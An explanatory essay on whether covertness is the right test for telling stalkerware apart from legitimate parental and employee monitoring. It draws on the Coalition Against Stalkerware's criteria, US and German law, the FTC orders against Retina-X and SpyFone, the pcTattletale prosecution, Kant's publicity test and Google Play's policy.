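# Covertness as the test that separates stalkerware from legitimate monitoring

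## What stalkerware is and why its functions do not identify it

Stalkerware is software that companies sell to individuals for watching another person through that person's phone, without consent and without a clear, lasting notice. Its functions do not identify it, because legitimate monitoring apps can have the same ones. For example, a mother installs an app on her ten-year-old's phone that sends her his location and text messages. She tells him what it does and leaves its icon and a notice on the screen. A man installs another app on his girlfriend's phone while she is asleep. It sends him the same kinds of data about her, but shows no icon or notice. Most people would call only the second app stalkerware, but an engineer who saw only a list of the data each app collects could not tell them apart.

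App stores, antivirus companies and courts all have to distinguish stalkerware from legitimate monitoring apps. So does the Coalition Against Stalkerware, founded in November 2019 by ten organisations, including antivirus companies, domestic-violence support groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. One of its aims, according to its *About Us* page, is to agree on criteria for detection. These bodies often ask whether the app hides from the monitored person, the one whose device, location or messages are being watched. The person or organisation watching is the monitoring party.

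### How the apps reach a phone and what they collect

According to *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), which the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives wrote with the EFF, most stalkerware requires unrestricted physical access to the phone, and installation can often take less than a minute. The person monitoring is therefore rarely a distant hacker. Google bans stalkerware from its Play store, so vendors mostly offer it on their own websites and buyers sideload it, which means installing it from outside the official store. Some abusers instead give a partner or a child a new phone with the app already on it, according to Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler's *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025).

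Physical access to a phone weakens its usual defences against malware. Android shows its warnings about sideloaded apps to whoever is holding the phone, and during installation that is the monitoring party, who can approve everything. For this reason, Google staff concede in *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) that Google's defences against sideloaded malware do not work well against stalkerware.

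Once installed, the app typically sends what it gathers to a web page where whoever is monitoring the phone can read it. Jadhav and colleagues examined 8,428 Android samples that the Coalition had collected up to December 2022, and searched their code for nine capabilities: tracking location, reading text messages, reading call logs, copying contacts, recording calls, following calendar entries, logging keystrokes, watching social media, and sending data off the phone. Other products can also access photographs, screenshots or the camera. A small group of apps in the same collection had none of these capabilities. They requested no permissions and contained only instructions for installing other stalkerware, so a definition by function would miss them.

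### Ordinary tools with the same functions

A definition by function would also include far too many apps. A dual-use app has a legitimate purpose but also lets someone monitor another person abusively. The standard example is an app for finding a lost phone, which works just as well when the owner is carrying the phone. Kleidermacher and colleagues add parental controls and the apps that companies use to track vehicles and employees, and note that many of these can read messages, follow a location and take photographs. They also include Google Maps. Millions of people use it to share their live location with relatives, but a stalker can use the same feature, so Google emails a monthly reminder to everyone involved in the sharing.

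Marketing does not separate stalkerware from legitimate monitoring either. In 2014 American prosecutors indicted the makers of a spying app called StealthGenie, and some vendors then appear to have switched from advertising to people with "cheating partners" to advertising to parents and employers. Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025) describe this shift in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*. They searched the web with phrases a parent might use to find parental controls, picked 20 apps that parents would have to install from outside the Play store, and compared them with 20 parental control apps from the store. Both groups offered the basic functions, such as location tracking.

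The groups did differ in some functions. Only sideloaded apps offered keystroke logging, remote use of the camera or screen recording. Twelve of the 20 sideloaded apps advertised the monitoring of dating apps, whose users have to be adults. Five had none of the features that are useful to a parent but of little use to a jealous partner, such as time limits and content filters, while every Play store app had some. An app that monitors dating apps and lacks parental controls was probably not built for parents. These differences suggest what the maker intended, but they don't settle what a given buyer is doing, since a man can also follow his girlfriend with an ordinary family locator.

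Existing lists of stalkerware show the same uncertainty. Maier and colleagues checked their 20 sideloaded apps against two public sets of indicators, the technical traces that investigators use to recognise known products. One set matched eight of the apps and the other 16, and neither publisher explained its criteria in detail. The stricter set also matched Life360, a family location app with more than 100 million downloads from the Play store.

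Kleidermacher and colleagues distinguish legitimate tools from stalkerware by whether there is consent between the two people or a legal framework that permits the tracking. That distinction seems right, but neither consent nor legal authority is a property of the software, so nobody can find either by taking an app apart.

Inspecting a phone may not even reveal who is being monitored. In InfoCity's *«Лаборатория Касперского»: многие взрослые не осознают, что сталкивались с цифровым насилием* (2026), a Russian press account, the head of a women's crisis centre in Nizhny Novgorod described a recent case in which a man used a child's phone to secretly track his former wife. An inspection of that phone might have shown only that a father was monitoring his child.

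### How many people it affects

The most widely quoted count comes from the security company Kaspersky, whose phone software warns users about stalkerware. Kaspersky's May 2026 report gives more than 34,000 affected users in more than 160 countries for 2024–2025, and 127,000 over five years. Kaspersky also identified 33 stalkerware families (groups of closely related apps) that it had not seen before. The count covers only phones that run Kaspersky's products and includes each user once, however many warnings the software raises.

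For comparison, Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* reported 31,031 users for 2023 and 29,312 for 2022. The newer figure must be a two-year total, because the five-year sum does not add up otherwise, so the yearly average has fallen to about 17,000. The fall could equally reflect a decline in stalkerware or a decline in the number of phones Kaspersky can check. When AV-Comparatives tested the company's Android app in September 2025, the app was not available on Google Play and the testers had to download it from Kaspersky's own site. The published figures do not include the number of phones covered, so rates cannot be compared across years.

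Other estimates are far higher. Kleidermacher and colleagues put the number affected by stalkerware on Android at about 1.5 million a year, but don't show how they arrived at it. In an online survey of 21,000 people that Kaspersky commissioned in January 2024, 7% said someone had secretly installed stalkerware on one of their devices, and 12% admitted installing it or changing settings on a partner's phone. These answers may be unreliable, since only 37% of respondents were confident they knew what stalkerware was. The Kaspersky count is best treated as a minimum.

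For the 2023 edition of its count, Kaspersky included only software that met the Coalition Against Stalkerware's detection criteria. The count therefore leaves out people tracked with other monitoring apps, such as a woman whose boyfriend follows her with a family locator.

### Three forms of covertness

Covertness means keeping the monitored person from knowing of the monitoring. It takes three forms, which often occur together but need not.

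- **Hidden operation** is running without a visible icon, notice or other sign. A woman's phone reports her location to her husband, and nothing on the screen gives it away.
- **Disguise** is appearing under a false name, icon or purpose. She scrolls through her apps and passes over one whose name sounds like part of the phone's own settings.
- **Evasion of detection** is avoiding or disabling security checks, or resisting discovery and removal. Her husband has switched off the phone's malware scanner, so it never warns her.

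Monitoring is disclosed, rather than covert, when the monitored person has been told about it, whether or not they agreed freely. One way to keep it disclosed is a persistent notification, which stays visible on the device for as long as the monitoring runs.

The three forms are not equally informative. In the comparison by Maier and colleagues, 17 of the 20 sideloaded apps used a disguised name and none of the Play store apps did. Google forbids disguise in its store, so this difference reflects the store's rules as well as the makers' intentions. The results were similar for security checks, as the vendors of 17 sideloaded apps told buyers to turn off Google's malware scanner.

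Resistance to removal hardly separated the groups. Sixteen sideloaded apps and 15 Play store apps used a special Android permission mainly to make themselves harder to uninstall. Makers of honest parental controls also want to prevent removal, because a child who knows about a time limit has good reason to delete the app that enforces it. Such an app can be impossible for the child to remove and still be in plain view. Seventeen of the Play store apps had a visible safeguard, such as a permanent icon, a periodic reminder or an activity page that the monitored person could open. Anyone who uses covertness as a test should therefore say which form they mean, and should probably give resistance to removal little weight on its own.

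### Three claims about covertness

People who object to stalkerware because it hides may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse because they all lead to the same conclusion in the case of the sleeping girlfriend.

The first, which could be called the *intrinsic claim*, is that covertness is itself a wrong. Suppose the man reads his girlfriend's messages for a year, never acts on anything he learns, and then deletes the app. On the intrinsic claim, he has still wronged her. She could not object, ask for his reasons, leave the phone at home or choose her words with him in mind, because he hid the monitoring from her. Telling her would have removed this wrong, though others might have remained.

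Public opinion only partly supports the intrinsic claim. In the Kaspersky survey, 54% of respondents rejected monitoring a partner without the partner's knowledge, down from 70% in 2021, and 38% thought it acceptable in some circumstances. 45% also rejected monitoring a partner's online activity with full knowledge and consent. The two questions were worded differently, so the gap between the results is not a precise measure, but a large share of respondents seem to object to the monitoring itself and not only to the secrecy.

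On the *evidential claim*, covertness is a sign of a separate wrong, which may be stalking, control or the lack of any right to watch. The reasoning is that a person who has permission gains little by hiding, while a person who lacks it must hide or risk losing access. The strength of the sign depends on how often abusive monitoring is covert compared with how often legitimate monitoring is. Finding a hidden app should raise suspicion a great deal if the first rate is much higher, but barely at all if the two are close. The comparison of parental control apps does not provide these rates, because it sorted apps by where parents get them and not by what buyers did with them.

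Covertness can also be an unreliable sign of wrongful monitoring. The owner of a stolen phone may track the thief covertly, and few people would think worse of her for it. Kleidermacher and colleagues also found, partly through interviews with domestic-abuse support groups, that targets often know about the app and that abusers often reveal it as part of the abuse. Both cases are consistent with the view that covertness is only evidence of wrongdoing. Someone who thinks covertness is wrong in itself would have to say either that the thief has lost his claim to be told or that other reasons outweigh it.

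The *enforcement claim* is about what a rule-maker can check. A reviewer with a test phone can see whether an app keeps its icon and shows a persistent notification, but not whether a wife agreed freely or which parent has custody. A ban on hiding may therefore be the best rule available even if much abusive monitoring is open and some hidden monitoring is harmless, just as a speed limit can be a good rule although it catches some careful drivers. However, a vendor can comply by adding a notice and changing nothing else.

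Evidence against one of these claims may not affect the others. If scanners missed most hidden apps, enforcement would be weaker, but the wrong done to the girlfriend would be the same. If most abusers monitored openly, the fact that an app wasn't hidden would be no reassurance, but a store could still have good reason to ban hidden apps.

The Nizhny Novgorod case shows another difference between the claims. If the app on the child's phone had a visible icon and the child knew about it, a store reviewer would approve it. On the intrinsic claim, the father would still have wronged his former wife, who did not know about the app. On the evidential claim, his secrecy towards her would be a reason for suspicion, but an investigator would have to ask about her to notice it, and her phone has no monitoring app.

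## Covertness as the dividing line: the Coalition's criteria, the law and the argument

The argument for using covertness as the dividing line is that a woman who doesn't know her boyfriend is watching her phone cannot object, and a boyfriend with a good reason to watch could usually tell her. Covertness is also easier to test for than consent, because an engineer can tell from the software whether it hides itself, but not whether the person being watched agreed to it. The Coalition Against Stalkerware uses covertness in both its definition of stalkerware and its criteria for detecting it. American and German law also contain versions of the idea, but they differ on what has to be secret.

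### The Coalition's definition

At its launch, the Coalition Against Stalkerware complained that the security industry had no agreed definition of stalkerware and no criteria for detecting it. The definition now in the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Information for tech companies* covers software that meets five conditions:

1. Vendors make it available "directly to individuals". Spyware that a company sells only to governments falls outside, however well it hides.
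2. It lets "a remote user" monitor activity on another user's device. A husband who picks up his wife's phone and scrolls through her messages is not using stalkerware.
3. That other user has not consented.
4. That other user gets no "explicit, persistent notification". A message that appeared once, during installation, would not be enough, because the husband would be the one to see it.
5. The monitoring happens "in a manner that may facilitate" surveillance of a partner, harassment, abuse, stalking or violence. Because of the word "may", nobody has to prove that harm occurred.

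The Coalition notes that an app does not have the user's consent merely because its installation requires physical access, an unlocked device, or a username and password. Installing such an app usually requires someone to hold the phone and unlock it, so a vendor could otherwise argue that whoever did this had the owner's permission. But many couples know each other's codes, and the man in the earlier example could pick up his girlfriend's phone because she was asleep, so unlocking a phone does not show that its owner agreed to what was then done with it.

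Software counts as stalkerware only if it meets both the third and fourth conditions, meaning that consent and notice are both missing. Suppose a man tells his girlfriend to keep a tracking app on her phone or move out, and she keeps it. She has hardly consented, but the app shows its icon and a permanent notice, so the definition doesn't cover it. The definition also doesn't cover an app that shows no notice if the woman being tracked agreed to share her location, at least for as long as her agreement still counts.

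The Coalition acknowledges that legitimate apps often play a role in abuse, but it wants a clear and narrow definition because abusers use stalkerware against their partners. A narrow definition seems reasonable for a label that antivirus companies have to attach to particular products. If the definition covered every app an abuser could force on someone, it would cover Google Maps, and the phone's owner would learn very little from a warning based on it.

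### The detection criteria

The definition describes how someone uses software, but a scanner sees only the software. The Coalition therefore recommends four criteria for detection. They pick out apps that:

- market themselves as enabling covert spying or surveillance;
- can track people, record their activity or control their devices without their "continuous consent and/or knowledge";
- can collect sensitive data, such as locations, call logs and passwords, and send it off the device, again without continuous consent and/or knowledge;
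- facilitate monitoring without consent, for example by hiding, being difficult to uninstall, requiring extra privileges, or using a false, random or blank name.

The Coalition does not specify how many of the four criteria an app has to meet. The second and third are broader than the definition, which applies only when consent and knowledge are both missing. Their "and/or" means that an app can meet them when only one is missing. The girlfriend who keeps a visible tracking app on her phone under threat knows about it but hasn't consented, so the app could meet the criteria even though it falls outside the definition.

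The Coalition's phrase "capable of" widens the criteria further. Nearly any family locator can track a person without their consent if someone else sets it up. An antivirus company that applied the second criterion literally would have to flag most of the parental controls on sale. The criteria make more sense as a list of things to look for, with the definition setting the limit, but then each company must decide how much weight to give to whether an app hides itself.

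The Coalition has also changed the wording of its definition and criteria. *'Stalkerware'* (Barker, 2019) reproduced them in the month the Coalition launched, and several differences from today's text affect how much depends on covertness.

| Subject | November 2019 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Link to abuse | Monitoring "in order to intentionally or unintentionally facilitate" it | Monitoring "in a manner that may facilitate" it |
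| Marketing | "for spying and/or surveillance" | "enabling covert spying and/or surveillance" |
| Sending data off the device | Only apps with this as their core function, where explicit consent and persistent notification are lacking | Any app capable of it without continuous consent and/or knowledge |
| Facilitating spying | By hiding the installation, hiding activity or using a different name | Hiding and false names are now examples, alongside difficult removal and extra privileges |

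The first change corrects a phrase that made little sense, since nobody acts in order to cause a result unintentionally. It also removes the need to ask what the maker intended. In the second change, the word "covert" ties the marketing criterion more closely to secrecy.

The last change makes covertness a less clear test than it was under the 2019 wording. An app could then meet that criterion only by concealing something, but now a visible app might meet it because it is hard to uninstall. Most of the Play store apps that Maier and colleagues examined also resisted removal, so the criterion probably now covers many parental controls that operate openly.

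### Why the Coalition looks at features before marketing

Most vendors of stalkerware sell it as something legitimate, such as parental control or anti-theft software. According to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Defining the Problem of Stalkerware*, this is why the definition focuses on technical features and not on marketing. A vendor can quickly replace "catch your cheating wife" with "keep your children safe", and some vendors seem to have done roughly that after the StealthGenie indictment. Making the app visible costs a vendor much more in sales, because it removes the secrecy a jealous customer was paying for.

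Marketing is still one of the four criteria, but it is useful mainly as evidence against an app. An advertisement for covert spying is good evidence, since a vendor has little reason to claim a purpose that could lead to legal action. Child-safety advertising is only weak evidence in an app's favour, because makers of stalkerware and makers of legitimate monitoring apps both have reason to use it.

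The Coalition's advice on handling detections also aims to give the monitored person the knowledge that the app withheld. If a scanner catches stalkerware during installation, the person holding the phone is probably the one installing it. The Coalition therefore wants the security company to notify the user through a separate channel, such as email, and not let anyone add the app to a list of safe software. If the scanner finds the app later, it should explain how this threat differs from ordinary malware and let the user choose whether to remove it, because the person who installed the app may notice its removal, and an abuser might react badly.

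### American criminal law and the pcTattletale plea

Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1968, makes it a crime to manufacture, possess, sell or ship a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The maximum prison sentence is five years. The section treats secrecy as a feature of the device's design and does not mention the consent of the person under surveillance.

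The U.S. Department of Justice's archived note *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* uses the legislative history to list the bugging devices that Congress originally targeted, including a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links, fountain pens and staplers. The same history exempts the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. Those microphones can also pick up speech from a distance, so the exemption cannot rest on what they record. A broadcast crew points its large dish at a football pitch openly, whereas a microphone in a cuff link has few uses except to deceive the person talking to its wearer. Congress used covertness to separate devices with similar capabilities, as app stores do today with monitoring apps.

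Secrecy matters even more under a separate prohibition, which makes it a crime to advertise any device, however innocent its design, by promoting its use for surreptitious interception. The Department of Justice, citing a 1974 appeal court decision, notes that this applies even when the interception would be legal. For example, federal law generally allows a person to record a conversation she is taking part in without telling the others, but a shop may not advertise a recorder for that purpose.

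Under the section, telephone and internet providers may make or own such devices in the normal course of their business, and so may government agencies and their contractors. The section concerns communications, so a hidden app that reported only a phone's location might fall outside it.

Prosecutors have seldom used the section against stalkerware. In January 2026 Bryan Fleming, founder of the Michigan company pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in federal court. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* reports a plea to one count of manufacturing, distributing, possessing and advertising intercepting devices. Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026) and Cluley's *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty in rare stalkerware prosecution* (2026) list more offences, including computer hacking and conspiracy. The single count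 is more likely to be right, because CyberScoop's report on the sentencing, *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*, also refers to one charge.

Malwarebytes reported in 2021 that the company had described its product as "employee and child-monitoring" software. But in a YouTube video, Fleming recommended it to people who suspected a spouse of dishonesty and assured them that the spouse "won't be able to see it". He also sent banners about catching cheating husbands to a Homeland Security Investigations agent who was posing as a marketer. The agent then posed as a woman who wanted the app on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help, according to an affidavit that The Record describes. A search of his email found similar requests from several real customers.

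In April 2026 a judge sentenced Fleming to supervised release and a fine of $5,000. CyberScoop reports that he was the first stalkerware maker convicted since 2014, when the maker of StealthGenie pleaded guilty, paid $500,000 and also avoided prison.

The plea shows that section 2512 can apply to a phone app, but because Fleming pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether hiding the app would have been enough on its own. Prosecutors also had advertisements aimed at suspicious spouses and emails in which Fleming offered to help. Another vendor could sell an identical app through a website about child safety and never offer to help anyone monitor a boyfriend. Its lawyer would argue that the app is "primarily useful" to parents, and the outcome would be much harder to predict.

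### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving a crime. Its first case against what it calls a stalking app ended in a settlement with Retina-X Studios, a Florida company that had sold more than 15,000 subscriptions to three apps before it stopped in 2018. According to the FTC, the company's legal policies described the apps as tools for monitoring children and employees, but it took no steps to make sure customers used them that way. It also gave purchasers instructions for removing the icon, so that the phone's user would not know the app was there.

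The settlement in the FTC's *Decision and Order* lets Retina-X sell monitoring apps again only under certain conditions. The apps may not require anyone to bypass the phone's security protections. Each purchaser must state in writing that the purpose is to monitor a child, or an employee or other adult who has given express written consent. Purchasers must also provide documents showing that they are an authorised user on the phone's service account. The app must show an icon with its name, and the icon must open a page stating what the app does, that it is running, and how to contact the company.

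For adults, the FTC's standard is stricter than the Coalition's definition. The Coalition calls an app stalkerware if consent and notice are both missing, whereas the FTC requires both. The visible app that the girlfriend keeps under threat would fall outside the Coalition's definition, but her boyfriend could not truthfully make the statement that Retina-X has to collect.

The purchaser could lie about consent. The company must obtain his statement that the other adult consented, but the order does not require it to see the written consent or speak to that adult. A husband on a shared family phone plan could probably produce the account document without his wife's help. The icon is the only condition that reaches the monitored person directly. This is a good practical argument for making visibility the main requirement, since the other conditions depend on the honesty of the purchaser, who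 is the person most likely to lie.

The order has one exception. A purchaser may switch off the icon after stating that he or she is the parent or legal guardian of a child who is the phone's main user. The order defines a child as someone under 13. Read literally, the order leaves no permitted purpose for the parents of a fifteen-year-old, who is neither a child under this definition nor an adult. The FTC may not have intended that, since one of the three apps was called TeenShield.

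The FTC did, however, let parents decide whether to hide monitoring from younger children, although it treated the same secrecy as unacceptable towards an adult. This exception leaves a gap, as the Nizhny Novgorod case illustrates. A father could truthfully state that his eight-year-old is the main user of a phone, switch off the icon, and learn where his former wife lives when the child goes to stay with her.

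The second case concerned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman. According to the FTC's later summary of its 2021 complaint, the agency alleged that SpyFone's apps secretly collected photographs, messages and locations. The apps appeared in the phone's settings under a label that made them look like part of the system, in order to "be more stealthy". The agency charged that SpyFone had sold secret monitoring without taking reasonable steps to ensure lawful use, but did not claim that secrecy was unlawful by itself. It also accused the company of misrepresenting its data security and its response to a 2018 breach that exposed the data of about 2,200 people.

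This time Zuckerman agreed to a ban on selling or promoting any surveillance app, service or business. Covertness helped to justify the order, but the order also forbids him to offer open monitoring, such as a family locator with a bright icon and a permanent notice.

Zuckerman asked the FTC in June 2025 to cancel or relax the order. He argued that SpyFone had closed and that the remaining duties burdened his unrelated businesses. Of the 27 public comments, about 21 opposed him, and the six in favour included one from Zuckerman himself and two from close friends. The FTC announced that its commissioners had refused the request in December 2025 by two votes to none.

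The FTC's reasons for the refusal had little to do with secrecy, so the decision adds nothing to the argument about covertness. It matters in practice because it keeps a stalkerware vendor out of the market. The FTC found that no law or fact had changed enough to justify reopening the case, since anyone could have foreseen in 2021 that a banned company would close. It also found that Zuckerman's current businesses collected significant amounts of personal information and that he had failed to comply with the order for part of the time since then.

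### Germany's ban on disguised devices

German law also prohibits making, selling or owning certain spying devices and, unlike section 2512, covers secret pictures as well as secret listening. Section 8 of Germany's telecommunications privacy act, which DATUREX's *Misuse of Telecommunications Installations* gives in an unofficial translation, applies to a device that imitates another object or passes as an everyday one. The device must also be particularly suitable, and intended, for secretly listening to private speech or recording someone's image. The law presumes that intention if the person affected cannot clearly recognise the recording function during normal use. As in the United States, a separate rule forbids advertising a device as suitable for secret recording, and public authorities have exemptions.

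Lawyers know the older version of this ban as a rule against *Minispione*, or miniature spying devices. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), used it against a talking doll called My Friend Cayla, objecting that the doll could transmit data without anyone noticing. Schwenke (2017), in *§ 90 TKG*, later asked how well the rule fits an age of smart products.

In a later notice to consumers, the Bundesnetzagentur (2024) reduced the law to whether a product can record sound or images without people noticing and whether it can send them wirelessly to another device. A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera is legal if a light or sound shows that it is recording, and illegal if it can film in secret. Smart glasses need a similar signal. The test depends on awareness, not consent, so a visitor who dislikes the camera but can see it has no complaint under this rule.

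The ban does not cover every kind of data either. According to *Verbraucherinformation zu Kinderuhren mit Abhörfunktion*, a German consumer notice about children's smartwatches, a watch may show parents their child's location but may not let them listen unnoticed to the child's surroundings. German law thus treats secret listening as worse than location tracking, even when parents do both. The ban on secret listening also protects people who never agreed to be monitored, such as a teacher or a friend's mother speaking near the watch.

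A court has recently questioned the regulator's reading of the law. In October 2024 the Bundesnetzagentur banned a retailer from selling a pet feeder with a camera that people could recognise only from close up and a microphone they could not see. The regulator proposed adding a permanent, fluorescent camera and microphone symbol, but the retailer refused. On 22 December 2025 the Administrative Court of Cologne suspended the ban, as heise online's *Cologne Court* reports. The judges held that the law applies only to a device disguised as an object with no recording function, even if the device can record unnoticed. They found that people who see an automatic feeder of this shape expect it to have a recording function. The decision is provisional, and the regulator can appeal.

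The Bundesnetzagentur considers hidden operation enough, provided the device can transmit, while the Cologne court also requires the device to be disguised as something else. The regulator's test protects people better, because someone who knows that feeders may contain cameras still doesn't know whether a particular feeder is filming her now. The court's test is closer to the wording of the statute.

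The German ban, as the court reads it, would work poorly against stalkerware, because everyone knows that a phone contains a camera and a microphone, and a hidden app doesn't change how the phone looks. The ban shows that a legislature can base a rule on secrecy without considering consent, but the existing rule may not cover monitoring apps.

### The argument, step by step

These rules are all based on an argument about how secrecy affects the monitored person and what it reveals about the person monitoring. None of them depends on the idea that monitoring is always wrong.

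The argument begins with the fact that consent requires knowledge. A woman whose boyfriend hides an app on her phone cannot refuse it, or leave him over it, because she doesn't know it is there. Secrecy therefore rules out consent in most cases. The exception is a person who agreed earlier to monitoring that she would not notice. Under the Coalition's phrase "continuous consent", her case depends on whether she could still change her mind.

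The next step is that a legitimate purpose can usually still be achieved when the monitored person knows about the monitoring. If a ten-year-old knows that his mother can see his location, she can still find him when he misses the bus. If delivery drivers know that the company tracks its vans, it can still plan its routes, and the drivers may make fewer unexplained detours. If the girlfriend finds out, her boyfriend's plan fails, because it depended on her behaving as though nobody were watching. The comparison by Maier and colleagues gives this step some support. Most of the Play store apps had a visible safeguard, so makers can evidently offer parents a working product without hiding it.

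The word "usually" matters, however. The owner of a stolen phone would lose her chance of recovering it if the thief knew she was tracking him, and police officers sometimes have legal authority to listen in secret. A parent who fears that an adult is grooming her daughter might worry that the messages will disappear if she says she is reading them. The American and German rules handle such cases by naming who may act covertly, while Google's store rules name the roles in which someone may monitor another person at all. A defender of the covertness test can accept these exceptions, since they show that secrecy needs a justification, not that it is harmless.

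The third step of the argument comes from the vendors' own conduct. Fleming's website warned customers against unlawful use, but he promised them that the person being monitored would never see the app. Retina-X's policies named children and employees as the people to be monitored, but the company told purchasers how to remove the app's icon. Hiding the app achieves very little when an adult has agreed to be monitored, so the feature is valuable mainly to customers whose targets have not agreed. A vendor that requires consent in its terms but builds its app to stay hidden has designed it for people who break those terms.

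A vendor might reply that hiding the app also prevents tampering, because a child who cannot see it will not try to delete it. This argument has some merit for young children, and the FTC seems to accept, in its exception for parents, that parents may have reasons to hide an app. It has almost no merit for adults, because an adult who has truly consented can be trusted not to tamper with the app, and if she wants it removed, she has withdrawn her consent.

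These steps support a strong presumption against hiding monitoring from an adult, but they don't show that visible monitoring is acceptable. Someone who knows about the monitoring can in principle refuse it, but knowing doesn't make refusal safe. A girlfriend facing eviction may have no real choice even if she knows everything about the app.

### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. He had in mind principles that a person cannot admit to without provoking everyone's resistance and so defeating the plan. The boyfriend's maxim might be "I will read my partner's messages secretly whenever I doubt her." If he announced it, she would lock her phone or leave, and the plan would fail.

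Kant meant the test mainly for politics and law, so applying it to a couple takes a further argument. Zinkin (2016) provides one, finding in Kant's moral philosophy a duty not to keep one's maxims secret. She takes "public" and "private" to describe how people relate to one another as well as what governments do. On that reading, the boyfriend owes his girlfriend an honest account of the principle he is acting on.

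The test still permits some secrets, because it applies only to the maxim of an action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on publicity. The action itself and the person's actual motives need not be fit for disclosure. A police force can announce that some of its patrol cars are unmarked without saying which ones, and drivers who know the policy still can't spot them. The owner of a stolen phone can likewise say openly that people may track phones that thieves have taken from them. Saying so doesn't tell the thief that she is tracking him today, so the principle still works when it is public, and it may deter some thefts. The test therefore rejects the boyfriend's secret monitoring but allows hers, whereas a simple rule against covertness would forbid both.

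This flexibility is also a weakness, because the result depends on how someone words the maxim. The boyfriend might claim to act on the principle that partners may check on each other when they have serious suspicions. He could say that in public and, judging by the Kaspersky survey, many people would agree with him. A man who applies the test alone will probably choose the wording that lets him continue.

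The legal philosopher David Luban addressed a version of this problem in 1996, in a passage about officials that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He suggested that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will have to. Facing an audience disciplines people more than imagining one does. Applied to phones, this is a good argument for a persistent notification, which shows the girlfriend the monitoring and lets her react, instead of relying on her boyfriend to judge whether his reasons could survive her reaction. But Luban's suggestion is about what works best in general, and it still leaves room for the justified secrecy that Kant's test allows.

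Philosophers also disagree about whether moral rules have to be public. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) defends the requirement that such rules be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. He is replying to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who attack the requirement. It gives a further reason to reject a general permission for partners to monitor each other secretly. If everyone knew about such a permission, anyone with a suspicious partner would have to treat their phone as possibly under surveillance, even if nobody was monitoring it.

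Passing the publicity test also doesn't make a maxim right, although failing it shows that the maxim is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the test with Kant's categorical imperative, which gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an action to be permissible. Kant explained that a wrong maxim can pass because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his maxims. A man who controls the rent, the car and the bank account can tell his girlfriend exactly what he is monitoring and why, and she will keep the app on her phone anyway.

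## Disclosure plus a permitted role: the rules of the app stores

Google requires monitoring apps in its Play store to be open about what they do, and it also restricts who may monitor whom, mainly allowing parents and employers. It therefore doesn't allow an app made for a man to monitor his girlfriend, even if he does so openly and would pass any test based on secrecy. Apple relies more on consent, visible signs of recording and control over which companies get the most powerful tools.

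### Google's conditions for monitoring apps

In the version effective from January 2026, Google's *Developer Program Policy* treats stalkerware as a category of malware. It defines stalkerware as code that collects personal or sensitive data from a device and sends it to a third party, either a company or another individual, for monitoring purposes. Read literally, that covers the mother who follows her ten-year-old's location, even though he knows about it. Google then exempts apps that developers design and market exclusively for monitoring another person, with parents and employers as its examples. An exempt app has to meet six conditions:

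- It must not present itself as a tool for spying or secret surveillance.
- It must not hide or cloak its tracking, or mislead users about it.
- It must show a persistent notification whenever it is running, and a unique icon that clearly identifies it.
- Its description in the store must disclose the monitoring.
- Neither the app nor its listing may give access to functions that break these rules, for example through a link to a non-compliant version hosted elsewhere.
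- It must comply with local law, which the developer is responsible for checking.

Google kept the same wording in the version effective from July 2026.

The second and third conditions deal with hidden operation and disguise. The fifth bars a vendor from getting a harmless app approved and then using it to send customers to a version that hides. Elsewhere in the policy, Google addresses evasion of detection by forbidding developers to ask users to turn off Play Protect, its malware scanner, or to trick them into doing so. Most of the sideloaded apps that Maier and colleagues examined would break that rule.

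Google is less clear about apps that resist removal. It lists apps that "abuse features to prevent them from being uninstalled or stopped" as an example of malware, yet most of the Play Store apps in the same comparison resisted removal. The word "abuse" presumably allows for parental controls, but the policy does not specify how much resistance is acceptable.

Google's conditions are stricter than the ones the FTC set for Retina-X. The FTC let parents switch off the icon on a minor child's phone, and it accepted an adult's written consent. Google requires the notification and icon even on a small child's phone, and it doesn't accept a partner's consent.

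### The clause on spouses

Google forbids using exempt apps to track anyone else, such as a spouse. The ban applies "even with their knowledge and permission" and even if the app shows a persistent notification.

Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks her husband to set up a monitoring app on her phone so that he can find her if she has a seizure away from home. The app shows a notification all day. The monitoring is not covert and she has consented to it, but Google Play still would not allow a developer to offer a monitoring app for this purpose.

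The clause therefore can't rest on the idea that secrecy is wrong or a sign of something wrong. The policy gives no reason for the clause, but the enforcement claim provides a plausible one. A reviewer can't distinguish this woman's permission from permission that a controlling husband has forced out of his wife, but can see from a store listing that an app is for couples.

The woman probably loses little, because she can share her location through Google Maps. But this means Google allows a couple to do with a general-purpose app what it forbids with a dedicated one. The difference presumably lies in the words "for monitoring purposes", since Maps has many other uses. Google can also cite its monthly reminders about location sharing.

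The clause mostly affects developers. If a husband puts an ordinary parental control app on his wife's phone, he breaks Google's rule, but Google has no obvious way to find out. The clause does keep developers from advertising to him in the store.

### How the policy has changed since 2020

Google's first version of the policy was more lenient towards monitoring a partner. Security Magazine's *Google bans stalkerware apps from the play store* (2020) quotes the September 2020 announcement, which ruled out tracking a spouse without their knowledge or permission "unless a persistent notification is displayed", so a notification alone would have been enough. The text that Google labelled as effective from 1 October 2020 dropped this exception and banned tracking a spouse outright.

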